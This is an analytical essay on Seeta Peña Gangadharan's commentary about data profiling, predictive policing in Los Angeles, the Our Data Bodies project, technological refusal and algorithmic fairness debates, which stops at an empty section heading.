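# Seeta Peña Gangadharan's public commentary on data surveillance and AI

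## From promoting internet access to warning about data profiling, 2009–2015

Seeta Peña Gangadharan is an associate professor of media and communications at the London School of Economics (LSE). She studies what happens to poor and marginalized people when governments and companies use collected data to run services. She has made her arguments in academic journals and, for general audiences, in newspaper debates, podcasts, talks and reports. According to her LSE profile, her career began with communications policy in the United States. For her doctorate at Stanford University, she studied the politics of policymaking at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications. She argued that inclusive official forums are not enough to make policy legitimate, because civil society groups and media institutions outside government also have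 to bring public concerns into them. She then held a postdoctoral post at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, worked as a senior research fellow at the Open Technology Institute, part of the Washington think tank New America, and joined LSE in 2015.

Gangadharan spent years promoting digital inclusion, the policy and practice meant to give everyone internet access and the skills to use it. By 2012 she was arguing that digital inclusion programs were leading people, unprepared, into data profiling, the use of collected data to sort people into categories in order to predict, target or judge them.

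### The broadband program

The Obama administration's main effort at digital inclusion was the Broadband Technology Opportunities Program. Congress created it in 2009 with money from the stimulus law that followed the financial crisis. In a 2019 post for an LSE blog, Gangadharan put its budget at $4.7 billion and listed its aims as prosperity, educational attainment and a more inclusive digital citizenry. *The downside of digital inclusion*, Gangadharan's 2015 article in *New Media & Society*, reports that about $450 million, roughly a tenth of the budget, went to public computing and digital literacy.

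She counted herself among the people who "celebrated" the program, and her LSE profile lists it among the funders of her research. So when she criticized digital inclusion, she was criticizing a movement she belonged to, and she never disputed the practical case for it. Few people could choose to stay offline. By 2012, she noted, 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies accepted job applications only online, and some government services were also online-only.

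Gangadharan came to dispute the assumption that an internet connection simply led to opportunity. In *Digital inclusion and data profiling*, published in *First Monday* in May 2012, she discussed examples of commercial data profiling alongside a longer history of low-tech profiling of poor people, communities of color, indigenous people and migrants. She argued that online surveillance affects every broadband user, but that these groups are potentially more vulnerable to its harms. If the people who ran inclusion programs kept ignoring privacy and surveillance, she warned, they risked bringing new users into online worlds that deepened their exclusion.

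### A search for a student's name

In a 2019 TEDxLondon talk, *Technologies of control and our right of refusal*, Gangadharan said she changed her mind in 2011, when she was promoting broadband adoption in Washington and starting to wonder about digital privacy. She was doing research at an organization that taught computer skills to low-income adults, and an instructor there told her about a student who had never been online. As a fun exercise, the instructor had helped the student search for her own name online, and the first result was an arrest record from years before.

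Gangadharan drew two lessons from it. First, the woman "didn't get to define herself" in her first encounter with the internet, because the search engine had done that for her, along with all the earlier users who had looked up names like hers on the assumption of criminality. Second, the record was a poor guide to the person, since an arrest is not a conviction and American police disproportionately target people of color.

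Gangadharan first told the story as a turning point in that 2019 talk. She had already published what looks like the same incident in her 2015 article, but with different details. In the article, it comes from fieldwork in 2012 and 2013, the instructor runs the search rather than the student, and the arrest is twenty years old. There may have been two incidents, or she may have compressed one for the talk. *Digital inclusion and data profiling* came out in May 2012, so if the search happened during the fieldwork, it probably confirmed a worry she already had rather than starting it.

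She still supported expanding internet access after the incident. In the same talk, she said "I still believe that" of her old conviction that the internet was like air or water, something everyone had a right to.

### What adult learners met online

The 2015 article gives the fullest evidence for her position in this period. Over eighteen months, Gangadharan worked with a citywide computer training center, a senior center, a social movement organization and a public library system, all in large northeastern cities and all mainly serving low-income communities of color. She observed seventeen classes, with forty adult students and five teachers, and held discussions with more than a hundred staff members while developing privacy lessons with them.

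She also checked digitalliteracy.gov, the federal government's website of teaching materials. In January 2012, eight of its 452 resources dealt with privacy, and in March 2013, eleven of 477 did. None covered surveillance or data profiling.

Most of the students expected the internet to help them find work or information, but they also expected to be watched, usually by the welfare office. At the training center, so many students were reluctant to do an exercise that involved emailing the mayor or another official that the center made it optional. An instructor explained that people were "afraid they're going to get on a list." Commercial tracking worried the students less, though one remarked, "Nothing is free in this country," when pop-up advertisements interrupted a lesson at the library.

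Some of the harms were concrete. A library user who needed a résumé tried a "free" service he had found through a search advertisement. He entered his job history and contact details page by page, and on the last page the company asked for money. He had none, so he left without a résumé, and the company kept his information. A student at the training center clicked a link in an email about job searches, gave a birth date, address and phone number, and then got incessant calls about a distance education course.

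In these cases, people handed over data because they needed something quickly and could not tell a reliable site from a predatory one. The cases provide less evidence about data profiling in the strict sense, the automated prediction of behavior from accumulated records. Students cannot see that happening, and Gangadharan relied on other researchers' studies of web tracking for evidence of it. She wrote that she had not designed the study to show systematic effects, and it could not have done so with only four organizations, all of which had volunteered. The narrower finding it best supports is that publicly backed programs taught people to open accounts and fill in forms but almost nothing about where their information went.

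In 2015 she wrote that nobody should have to choose between going online and feeling safe, and she called for regulation. She argued that the FCC already had the legal authority to make privacy and security core features of broadband programs, and that with the right rules, teachers and librarians could help users protect themselves.

### How lenders found subprime borrowers

Gangadharan's main example of profiling at scale came from the financial crisis itself. Subprime loans are loans to people with weak credit, usually on worse terms. In her 2019 LSE post, which draws on her earlier writing, she describes how digital marketing helped create demand for them:

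1. Online marketers built innocuous-looking websites where visitors could work out what kinds of loans they might qualify for.
2. Lenders mined demographic data and turned to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, to find areas worth targeting.
3. Most of those areas were Latino and African American, and lenders aimed what some called "ghetto loans" at the people who lived there.

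She saw a "cruel irony" in what followed. These loans helped cause the crisis that led to the stimulus law. That law then paid for a program to bring the same kinds of communities online, where marketers could reach them more easily.

Mierzwinski and Chester's (2014) independent account of the industry supports her description of how it works. American law regulates credit bureaus, whose reports lenders use to judge borrowers, more strictly than marketing lists. They write that in 1997 the credit bureau Equifax spun off a data broker, ChoicePoint, specifically to escape regulation as a bureau. Instant online credit evaluations and lead generation, the business of collecting and selling details of likely customers, then blurred the line between judging borrowers and advertising to them.

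Gangadharan does not estimate in her post how many subprime loans began with an online calculator or a broker's list, and her claim that the crisis "relied on" this network is stronger than the steps she sets out can support. But unlike the résumé scam, the subprime example shows how data could harm people even if it was accurate. Lenders harmed people by knowing who they were and where they lived, so correcting errors in the files would not have helped.

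### The New York Times debates of 2014

In February 2014 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and other groups endorsed principles for "big data," the analysis of very large collections of records. The foreword to *Civil Rights Big Data Our Future* (2014) describes this as the first time national civil rights organizations had spoken publicly about what privacy and big data meant for communities of color, women and other disadvantaged groups. The endorsing groups' first demand was an end to "high-tech profiling."

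In August 2014, Gangadharan contributed to the New York Times debate *Is Big Data Spreading Inequality?*, a set of short opposing essays. The White House and the Federal Trade Commission had called for a law that would let consumers know what data companies collected about them and sold. Gangadharan argued that profiling aids discrimination in lending, hiring and marketing. She wrote that commercial profiling was worsening existing inequities and "could turn de facto discrimination into a high-tech enterprise." De facto discrimination exists in practice without any law requiring it. She claimed that companies sorting people by data about their present circumstances would reproduce existing inequality faster and on a larger scale.

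Many people have a "thin file", a credit history too short for an ordinary lender to judge. In response to Gangadharan, Jake Rosenberg of the online lender LendUp argued that companies like his could create new sources of data on how such people handled credit, so that lenders could serve them. This is a real benefit if it works, and a general restriction on the use of data would put it at risk. Rosenberg had an obvious commercial interest in the argument, though that does not make it wrong. But he treated access to credit as the goal. The borrowers in Gangadharan's subprime example got credit and were hurt by the kind of loan they received. Richer data can help a lender find people who will accept a bad loan as easily as people who deserve a better one. Settling the disagreement would require knowing what borrowers with thin files paid and how they fared afterwards.

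Maurice Mitchell, a community organizer, made the different point that analysts can use big data to expose and remedy discrimination, for instance in housing. Two months later, Gangadharan put her name to a paper that made the same point about policing. She had little reason to object to Mitchell's proposal to use data to scrutinize institutions, because her complaint was about institutions using data against people.

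Her second Times piece came out that September. According to the *Seeta Peña Gangadharan* page of Data & Society, the research institute where she was then a fellow, she argued for privacy by default, meaning products that protect users without requiring them to change a setting. She wrote that protections of this kind help people trust technology again, both to make their lives better and to support collective self-government. Her classroom observations give a more practical reason for privacy by default. Students who struggled to type a web address in the right box clicked straight through privacy policies, even when an instructor had told them to read carefully. Defaults would help people like these, whom other protections fail, because they require no skill. But a default set by a phone or browser maker would not have protected the man who typed his job history into a fake résumé service.

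### Predictive policing

Gangadharan also spoke about policing in the fall of 2014. Predictive policing uses data analysis to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. James Coldren, who advised police departments on such tools, explained the simplest version in Carnegie Council's *The Bright Side to Big Data* (2014), an October podcast about the benefits and risks of data. Analysts take three to five years of reports on a crime such as vehicle theft, mark the areas where thefts cluster, and send officers there. Some departments also keep lists of the people they consider the most prolific offenders.

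Coldren conceded that thefts might have fallen anyway, and that officers who follow the numbers blindly end up chasing crime from corner to corner. His favorite example was from Indio, California, where analysts found that high truancy in a neighborhood preceded high burglary by about two years. The response was to work in the schools and offer parenting classes. Other guests were harsher. The security expert Bruce Schneier called predictive policing "thinly disguised racism", and the Oxford professor Viktor Mayer-Schönberger said it was circular, because police find more crime where they look harder and then take this as proof that the forecast was right.

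The host introduced Gangadharan as another skeptic, but she declined to condemn the tool itself. She said one had to ask about a technology's context, and "What are the values that are informing its use and application?", rather than whether it was good or bad. She spent the rest of her time on ownership. In workshops, she asked people to list the communications technologies they used and then say which they owned and which belonged to a company or a government. Everywhere, people found that they controlled very little, a realization she expressed as "I don't set those rules." One alternative that came up repeatedly was a community network, which local people set up and run themselves, though she warned that safety on such a network is not automatic and that its members have to keep negotiating it. The episode was about the bright side of big data, but the benefit that interested her was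 control over the infrastructure, which better analysis does not provide.

The same month, she helped write a series of briefing papers for the Data & Civil Rights conference. Data & Society lists primers under her name on education, consumer finance, housing, employment, health and the basic concepts of data mining. Another that she co-wrote, on criminal justice, makes the argument about policing in detail, using an example from the law professor Frank Pasquale (Rosenblat, Wikelius and colleagues, 2014, in *Data & Civil Rights*). White people and members of racial minorities are equally likely to carry drugs or guns, but in New York City the police mostly stopped and frisked minorities, so more of them acquired criminal records for possession. An algorithm trained on those records may treat race, or traits associated with race, as signs of crime.

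They added that officers and judges may hesitate to overrule a computer because they could be blamed if they turned out to be wrong. In one case, an automated license-plate reader misidentified a Black woman's car as stolen. An officer noticed a discrepancy, but the police still held her at gunpoint and arrested her.

Yet the primer is more even-handed than her solo writing. It acknowledges that an algorithm constantly updated with new data might shed some of the old prejudice if the new data are free of it. It describes a pretrial risk tool that left out education, neighborhood and socio-economic status, but notes that the tool still used criminal history, which reflects unequal policing. It also praises a North Carolina project that searched more than a decade of traffic-stop records for racial profiling by the police, which put Mitchell's argument into practice. Since five people wrote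 the primer, it is unclear which of these concessions were Gangadharan's.

At the 2014 Facing Race conference she also sat on a panel about surveillance and racial justice. Race Forward's *Seeta Gangadharan* page describes a session that placed the then-recent National Security Agency spying scandal within a long history of government surveillance of movements led by people of color. In her fieldwork, the adult learners she observed talked about welfare offices and local officials, and never raised surveillance in connection with national security.

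Her third New York Times piece, in November 2015, answered the question "Can Crime Be Ethically Predicted?" According to Data & Society's summary, she argued that bias is inherent in the technical systems used in predictive policing. That sounds like a stronger claim than she had made on the podcast a year earlier, when she said everything depended on context and values. The two positions are consistent if "inherent" refers to systems that developers have already built from police records. The primer connects them by describing the values behind an algorithm as "baked into its design." On that reading, a police department cannot make such a system fair just by using it with good intentions.

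Others in the debate shared the premise. Patel (2015), in *Can Predictive Policing Be Ethical and Effective?*, warned that an algorithm fed mainly with crimes committed by Black people will send officers to Black neighborhoods. Patel also noted that a handful of studies had found short-term drops in crime at predicted hot spots, while others had found no significant effect or diminishing returns. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), the Human Rights Data Analysis Group summarized a study that showed how predictive policing software may amplify bias already present in police data.

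The sociologist Andrew Papachristos offered an alternative. His research suggests that gun violence concentrates in social networks, so some people in a dangerous neighborhood run a much higher risk than others. American Scientist's *Beyond Data-Driven Policing* compares the pattern to a virus spreading through a community and notes that the same data can point to likely victims as well as likely suspects. In the Times, Papachristos called for what the Harvard Pop Center summarizes as a "victim-centered approach", with the community involved in how police use the data.

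In one case from the primer, Chicago police used an algorithm to map people it rated as likely to commit violence, and an officer went to Robert McDaniel's home to tell him he was on the list. McDaniel had never committed a violent offense and had had no recent contact with the police. If someone had come to offer him protection instead, a mistaken prediction would have harmed him far less. Papachristos's proposal therefore answers a good part of Gangadharan's objection, the part about what happens to people an algorithm wrongly picks out. It doesn't change where the data comes from, and it relies on the police, who hold the list, to keep treating the people on it as potential victims.

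*Fairness in algorithmic policing* calls the argument from biased data inconclusive, but argues that predictive policing can be unfair even when its forecasts are unbiased, because it can place unequal burdens on citizens. If that is right, Gangadharan's 2015 conclusion does not depend on her premise about biased data. A perfectly accurate forecast could still lead to more patrols, and more stops of innocent people, in neighborhoods that already have the most of both.

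## Community research and the argument for refusing technology, 2015–2021

Gangadharan gathered her early evidence in classrooms, watching people go online for the first time. Around 2015, she and several colleagues began studying people in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles whose records police, welfare offices, landlords and employers already held. Their research collective, Our Data Bodies, examines how data collection affects poor, working-class and marginalized communities in the United States. She used its interviews to argue for technological refusal, which means declining, alone or with others, to accept a technology on the terms its operators set.

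### Our Data Bodies in three cities

Tamika Lewis worked in Charlotte, Tawana Petty in Detroit and Mariella Saba in Los Angeles, while Gangadharan took part from London. Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*, a book about high-tech tools that profile and punish the poor, co-wrote the collective's 2018 interim report. According to Allied Media Projects, a Detroit nonprofit that supports community media, Saba brought together conversations in the Los Angeles Community Action Network, the Skid Row community and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns against police surveillance.

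The project covered public assistance, fair housing, community development and re-entry (the return to ordinary life after prison). Some of the people it studied were leaving social media to avoid being targeted. According to LSE's *Our Data Bodies* page, some of the project's funding came from the Digital Trust Foundation, which Facebook set up after a class action against it.

*Reclaiming our data* (Petty, Saba et al., 2018) reported that by the summer of 2018 the team had completed nearly 135 in-depth interviews in the three cities' most historically marginalized neighborhoods. The following year, Gangadharan put the number at nearly 140. Interviewees described trading away their data to meet basic needs, having their families separated by prison, deportation or foster care, and losing jobs, housing and benefits because of old records. They wanted privacy, but they also wanted institutions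 to see and hear them as whole human beings.

Interviews like these are good evidence of how something happens to a person. When people in three cities with rather different troubles describe the same experience, the cause is unlikely to be one badly run welfare office. But the interviews can't show how common the experience is, or how much of someone's hardship comes from the data rather than from poverty. Petty and colleagues also write in the report that data stays with their interviewees "far longer than more advantaged groups". That may well be true, but the interviews can't support the comparison because they were all done in marginalized neighborhoods.

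The researchers did not present themselves as neutral. In Terra Firma's *Our Data Bodies*, a profile written in the collective's voice, they call their method "storytelling as research" and treat big data and surveillance as "arms of white supremacy." This justifies some caution about the patterns they chose to emphasize, but gives much less reason to doubt what people told them about their own lives.

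### Power not paranoia

The collective had planned from the start to produce teaching material as well as findings. *Digital defense playbook* (Gangadharan, Petty and colleagues, 2018) is a workbook in English and Spanish that community groups can use to run their own workshops. It combines instructions for group activities with tip sheets, reflection pieces and stories from the research. The format began with quick tips about data and algorithms that Lewis compiled in 2017, inspired by what people in Charlotte had told her.

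The activities use analogies and everyday situations, such as dealing with the police, a hospital or the welfare office, so that people can take part without technical training. Gangadharan reproduced one piece of the workbook, "Mapping Your Data Self," in her 2019 LSE post.

Saba developed "power not paranoia," the framework behind the workbook, in Los Angeles. People who learn how much institutions record about them may become more frightened, and frightened people tend to withdraw. The workbook was meant to discuss surveillance in a way that eased the strain of living under it and helped people act together. Gangadharan had seen the problem in her earlier fieldwork, where students avoided emailing the mayor in case they ended up on a list. Simply teaching those students more about surveillance could have made them even less willing to write.

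### The TEDxLondon argument

In her 2019 TEDxLondon talk, Gangadharan used the research to make an argument to a general audience. She began by describing how the internet had changed since she first used it in 1992. Five companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Alphabet) had earned more than $800 billion in the previous year. Computers could find patterns in people's data and predict what they would do or buy. People no longer had to "go online," because connected devices could reach them whether they knew it or not. She argued that these changes created a risk of "new levels of social control" by machines and by "the people or institutions behind them." Under such control, people find it hard to make independent choices or have power over decisions about their lives.

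Her next step was that this control deepens existing disadvantage, and she used interviewees from each city to make the case:

- Jill, in Charlotte, had pleaded guilty to writing worthless checks in 2003. Almost fifteen years later the conviction still kept her out of permanent work, and basically all her jobs had been temporary or contract positions.
- Bebop, in Detroit, had been through a foreclosure, a bankruptcy and a utility shutoff. All of it was on record for anyone to see when she tried to provide for her children and grandchildren.
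- Mika, in Los Angeles, lived in public housing, where residents went through a review every year and had to show that they were still poor. She said the system was made to "keep you right where you are."

Gangadharan concluded that data-driven systems, which use collected data to make or guide decisions about people, are "a set-up." Jill's case best supports this conclusion. Employers can now look up an old conviction in seconds, which gives them a power over applicants they once lacked, and Jill's conviction comes up in one application after another. Mika's case is weaker evidence about technology, because a housing authority could run the same review on paper. The trap she describes comes largely from a rule that people must stay poor to keep getting help. "Set-up" also suggests that someone intended the result. Interviews with the people affected cannot establish intent, but they do show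 that the systems can hold people back whether or not their designers meant them to.

The LSE post gives the example of the Coordinated Entry System, a digital welfare system that Los Angeles uses to decide who gets housing. Gangadharan wrote that when people are turned down and cannot find out why, being digitally included can feel like being kept in their place.

From there she argued that people may reject such systems. She based this on dignity and choice rather than on any existing legal right, and she said that many of the people her team had met were already doing it. Gangadharan named several forms of refusal:

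- going to "staggering lengths" to correct records that put them in the wrong category
- adding "noise," meaning false or misleading data, to confuse a system
- leaving social media to escape targeting and abuse
- rebuilding human relationships, finding ways to redistribute resources, and "building power not paranoia"

This idea of refusal is broad enough to include asking an agency to correct a file, even though the person asking accepts, at least for now, that the agency will keep one. These forms of refusal share an attitude that Gangadharan illustrated with Sam, a Detroiter who had not "surrendered" to the idea that the people in charge would do as they liked.

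She thought other people failed to learn from these examples because they believed that the problem was somebody else's or that better technology would solve it. To the first belief, she replied that everyone is subject to companies' "dark patterns," designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make, and that the manipulation could extend to how people vote.

### People who cannot say no

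The individual tactics on Gangadharan's list would have done little for the people she quoted. Jill's conviction was real, so she had no error to correct, and false data elsewhere would not have hidden it from an employer who ran a background check. Mika could have lost her home by skipping the annual review. A welfare claimant who adds false data to her own file risks an accusation of fraud.

James, Hynes and colleagues (2023), in *From access and transparency to refusal*, favor refusal over reforms based on access or transparency, but concede that people who rely on government services have few concrete chances to refuse. Their example is Robo-debt, an automated Australian program that used averaged income figures to calculate welfare overpayments, often wrongly. The government made recipients disprove the debts. If they ignored the demand, it could take money from their income or send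 private debt collectors, and it recovered money from former claimants even while their appeals were under way. The program was eventually ruled unlawful, but until then people who refused to respond usually ended up worse off.

Gangadharan argued that refusal has to become collective. In the LSE post, she wrote that individuals already refuse technology every day, and that turning this into something more organized "will take great effort." She pointed to the campaign against two data-driven policing programs in Los Angeles as a model.

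### The campaign against LASER and PredPol

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) in one area of the city in September 2011, with federal funding. The most detailed public account is the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). By then LASER covered 16 of the department's 21 areas, and the other five were due to join that year. One part sent more officers to places with a lot of gun and gang crime, and the other scored individuals. Under the original rules, a person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for each "quality police contact" in the previous two years.

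The twelve people with the highest scores in each area went on a list of "chronic offenders." Officers received a bulletin with each person's photograph, address, vehicles and arrest history. It carried a warning that the person was not wanted and that officers could not stop anyone based on the bulletin alone. Department staff said a "quality" contact was one recorded in connection with a gun, but none of the documents they gave the inspector general defined the term. Adding a point for each contact also risks circularity, since officers who pay more attention to someone can raise that person's score.

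PredPol was a separate program that used predictive policing software. LASER relied more on people, and analysts picked many of its locations. Gangadharan's argument covers both because she objects to what institutions do with data, however sophisticated the software is.

According to Gangadharan, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition started researching and organizing when the news media began to report on high-tech policing. By 2016 its members were going every week to meetings of the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department, to shut them down. They filed public records requests to find out how the programs worked, and sued when the city denied them. In 2018 they demanded an audit. They also worked with local groups and academics, who told the commission that the research in favor of PredPol was unreliable and involved conflicts of interest.

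Other records support much of this. The Coalition published a report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, in May 2018 and asked the inspector general to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. According to Courthouse News, the report argued that the tools depended on data from racial profiling. On July 24 the Coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California spoke at a special meeting of the commission, which ordered the review three weeks later. After the July meeting the department told its areas to stop entering people into the chronic offender database. The inspector general published the review in March 2019. The department ended LASER in April, the day after another commission meeting.

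Gangadharan called the Coalition "instrumental" in this, and for LASER the word seems fair. Without its pressure there might well have been no review, and the review gave the department grounds to stop. The department's spokesman gave a narrower explanation, saying the data was "inconsistent" and needed reassessing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). But Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith said the programs had "eroded public trust" and thanked community members who had long raised concerns. The Coalition had been a partner of Our Data Bodies from the start, so Gangadharan was describing an ally, but Goldsmith's comments give her account some independent support.

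The inspector general's review had awkward findings for both sides. It found that areas chose chronic offenders inconsistently and that nobody supervised the program centrally, which fits the Coalition's complaint that the labels were unreliable. But most people on the lists had few or no contacts with the police, and officers often reported that they could not find them. Officers also spent fairly little time in the targeted locations, and much of the recorded time came from cars that were out of service or driving through.

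If those findings are right, LASER probably produced less extra policing than the Coalition's Hamid Khan said, and probably reduced crime less than Chief Michel Moore said when he credited the department's data programs with the lowest crime rates in years. Neither claim is settled, because the inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions about crime from the figures, and the records of police activity also had gaps.

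Gangadharan's other claim, that the Coalition helped in "pressing pause" on PredPol, is harder to defend for 2019. The department said in April 2019 that it still planned to use data tools, and it did not end PredPol until April 2020, when Moore cited the pandemic's strain on its budget. The department was also planning a revised program for individual offenders, with narrower selection, a way to appeal and central oversight, within a new approach called "precision policing." This plan was compatible with its earlier decision, because it had given up LASER over inconsistent data, a problem that better data would fix. The Coalition objected to the policing itself, and one of its members, Jamie Garcia, told the Los Angeles Times that "the fight is not over."

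Gangadharan presents the campaign as a form of civil disobedience. Disrupting meetings fits that description, but the records requests, the lawsuit and the audit are ordinary ways of holding a government to account. These methods worked because Los Angeles had a records law, a civilian commission and an inspector general with access to police files. She had made a similar argument in her doctorate, that official forums need organized groups outside government to bring public concerns to them. The campaign, her best example of refusal, therefore relied on officials more than her talk suggests.

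### Exclusion as a choice

Soon afterwards she applied the idea to digital inclusion, the cause she had started with. People who promote internet access usually treat exclusion as a loss for those who lack a connection or the skills to use one. In *Digital exclusion*, a chapter in a book on technology and democratic theory, Gangadharan (2020) argues that people can also exclude themselves on purpose by rejecting the terms on which a technology is offered. Using examples from community organizers and residents in Detroit, she argues that people who refuse together can gain political power, imagine different systems and demand better ones. She returned to the subject in a talk at the University of Washington in April 2021.

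The chapter improves her answer to the objection about dependence because it distinguishes refusing a service's terms from giving up the service. Mika wanted to stay in public housing but objected to having to prove every year that she was doing badly. A tenants' group could fight that requirement while its members kept their homes.

But a household that has rejected broadband looks the same in the statistics as one that cannot afford it, so a government that would rather not pay for access could describe both as refusal. Gangadharan still believed that everyone had a right to access, so her position depends on someone asking people why they are offline. James and colleagues also worry that companies and governments could adopt the language of refusal and dismiss complaints by saying that anyone can "just say no."

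Collective refusal is a good answer to some systems but an incomplete one to others. No resident could opt out of LASER on their own, but a campaign helped end it for everyone. LASER gave the people on its lists nothing they needed, so they lost nothing when it closed, whereas benefits and housing systems provide things people cannot do without. James and colleagues cite the participants in Our Data Bodies as an example of collective refusal, but they had not found such refusal on a wide scale in welfare.

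The closest example they give is from Sweden, where strikes by workers ended a plan to automate decisions about benefits. They also discuss "second-hand refusal," in which engineers and researchers decline to build or study harmful systems. Strikes and second-hand refusal could both protect people who aren't in a position to refuse for themselves. But second-hand refusal leaves the decision with professionals, while Gangadharan wanted the people these systems track to have the power to reject them.

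It also matters whether people already depend on the technology they refuse. The Swedish workers stopped a system before anyone depended on it. Toronto residents did the same when they campaigned against a data-gathering waterfront district planned by Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, although the company blamed the pandemic when it withdrew in 2020. Tenants like Mika already live under the system they object to, and they need somewhere to live while they fight it.

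## Criticism of technical fixes, workplace surveillance and AI policy, 2019–2026

When the Los Angeles police gave up LASER, they planned to replace it with a better-run version. Gangadharan doubted that better versions of such systems were enough. Her 2019 LSE post discussed the two remedies she thought dominated public debate. Companies could build fairer or more ethical technology, and regulators could break up network monopolies. She objected that both "concentrate power and choice in tech elites and political elites." Under either remedy, the people a system tracks still can't refuse it.

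The same reasoning applies to other popular remedies, such as hiring more diverse engineers or persuading companies to be kinder. These might change who makes decisions, or how considerately they make them, without giving the people affected any power over those decisions. Gangadharan called the remedies limited, not useless. Her objection is about power, so proof that a fairer algorithm works would not refute it, though the objection would matter less to someone the algorithm had kept out of jail.

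### What European campaigners said about algorithms

Gangadharan developed the argument more fully in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination* (2019), written with Jędrzej Niklas, who studies how governments use data and how this affects marginalized people's rights. They mainly criticized algorithmic fairness, the attempt to define and reduce unjust differences in how an algorithm treats groups of people. They argued that technical adjustments are not enough to prevent discrimination, because people disagree about what fairness requires and because discrimination also occurs through laws, institutions and habits that engineers do not control. They thought research on "data justice" took a wider view but still kept technology at the center.

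For an alternative, Gangadharan and Niklas turned to the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who distinguishes three kinds of injustice. Maldistribution is an unfair division of money and resources, misrecognition is disrespect for a social group, and misrepresentation is exclusion from political decisions. Fraser's standard for a just society is "participatory parity," meaning that everyone can take part in social life on equal terms. On this theory, technology can make any of these injustices worse, but it is not their main source. Gangadharan and Niklas called this approach "decentering" technology.

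To find out whether anyone already thought this way, they interviewed 30 people at 28 European civil society organizations between August 2017 and March 2018. Some of the organizations worked on poverty, human rights or the rights of particular minorities, and others on digital and consumer rights. The first four people they tested their questions on did not recognize or relate to the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "data-driven discrimination," so they began asking about technology and data more generally.

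Most interviewees had no stories about automated systems. They talked about police violence against Roma, hate speech, and migrants and poor people who could not get basic services. When they did describe harm from data, the technology was usually simple:

- Local police in Sweden created a register of Roma in their own area, which grew to include Roma across the country.
- A Polish city tried to build a database of homeless people for shelters, courts and the police.
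- Britain's health service agreed to share data with the Home Office, which handles immigration, and many migrants avoided health care for fear of surveillance.
- Migrant parents in Poland could not enroll a child in kindergarten online if the child had no national ID number.

A test for algorithmic fairness would not have detected any of these, because no algorithm was making predictions about anyone. Better data would not have helped the Roma either, because a more accurate register would only have made them easier to find.

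The interviews also complicate any blanket objection to data collection, because antipoverty and human rights groups wanted more data about minorities, with legal safeguards, to prove unequal treatment. Digital and consumer rights groups were warier and tended to describe surveillance as harming everyone equally. One interviewee said, "we don't feel that we have a mandate to speak out against racism."

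The interviews are good evidence of what campaigners paid attention to. Gangadharan and Niklas went further and concluded that unfair machine learning is not the primary means of discrimination. They may be right, but the interviews cannot establish it, because people often don't know that an algorithm has turned them down. The adult learners in Gangadharan's earlier fieldwork could not see data profiling happen either. Gangadharan and Niklas also acknowledge that interest in algorithms might have been higher after the interviews, which were ending just as news broke that Cambridge Analytica had misused social media data to influence elections.

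Exclusion from political decisions hardly came up in the interviews, although it is the injustice closest to Gangadharan's complaint about elites. Gangadharan and Niklas suggest this may be because they interviewed professional organizations rather than social movements. Their study therefore supports the claim that technology is only part of the problem more strongly than the claim that elites have too much say. The study is also milder than the LSE post, since they say their approach does not "exclude or devalue technically centered approaches."

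### Can a better algorithm make decisions fairer?

The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. But the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) points out in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that COMPAS did meet another standard, calibration, which means that defendants with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

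These standards can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 percent of people labeled high risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of people labeled low risk. The tool labels 50 of the 100 people in the first group high risk, but only 20 of the 100 in the second. In the first group, 60 people do not reoffend, and 20 of them (33 percent) were labeled high risk. In the second, 72 people do not reoffend, and 8 of them (11 percent) were labeled high risk. The tool is calibrated, but among people who do not reoffend, those in the first group are three times as likely to be labeled high risk. When groups reoffend at different rates, no method can satisfy both standards unless it predicts perfectly. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and that decision can't be derived from statistics.

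This helps Gangadharan's argument, but it does not show that the attempt is hopeless. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021), the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that many algorithms in American criminal justice have been biased, secretive or no more accurate than judges. They blame poor design and weak regulation, and compare algorithms with the people who would otherwise decide. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth did. Judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. Bias in a judge is hard to detect and harder to correct, but anyone with access to an algorithm can test and change it.

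Their main example is a tool they helped build for New York City, which advises judges on whether to release defendants awaiting trial. The previous tool recommended release for 41 percent of white defendants and 32 percent of Black defendants. The new one, which the city introduced in November 2019, recommended release for 83.9 percent of Black defendants and 83.5 percent of white defendants. Judges still made the final decisions, which favored white defendants by three percentage points despite the nearly equal recommendations.

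The tool's builders are reporting on their own work, and a recommendation to release someone does not guarantee their release. Even so, the findings are serious evidence against the view that technical fixes change nothing. The judges' response also supports Gangadharan and Niklas's point that fixing an algorithm does not fix the institution that uses it.

Much of the improvement depended on how city officials chose to use the predictions. Because the predictions were more accurate, the city could recommend many more releases without expecting more people to miss court, and officials set the thresholds to do that. They could instead have kept releases low and used the same predictions to jail people more selectively. Defendants benefited from the officials' choice but did not make it, and Gangadharan objects to this kind of arrangement.

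Who sets such thresholds might matter a good deal. Narayanan describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. Respondents valued liberty so highly that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. Adjusting the algorithm would not be enough for a city that took those answers seriously.

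### Redesigning the organization

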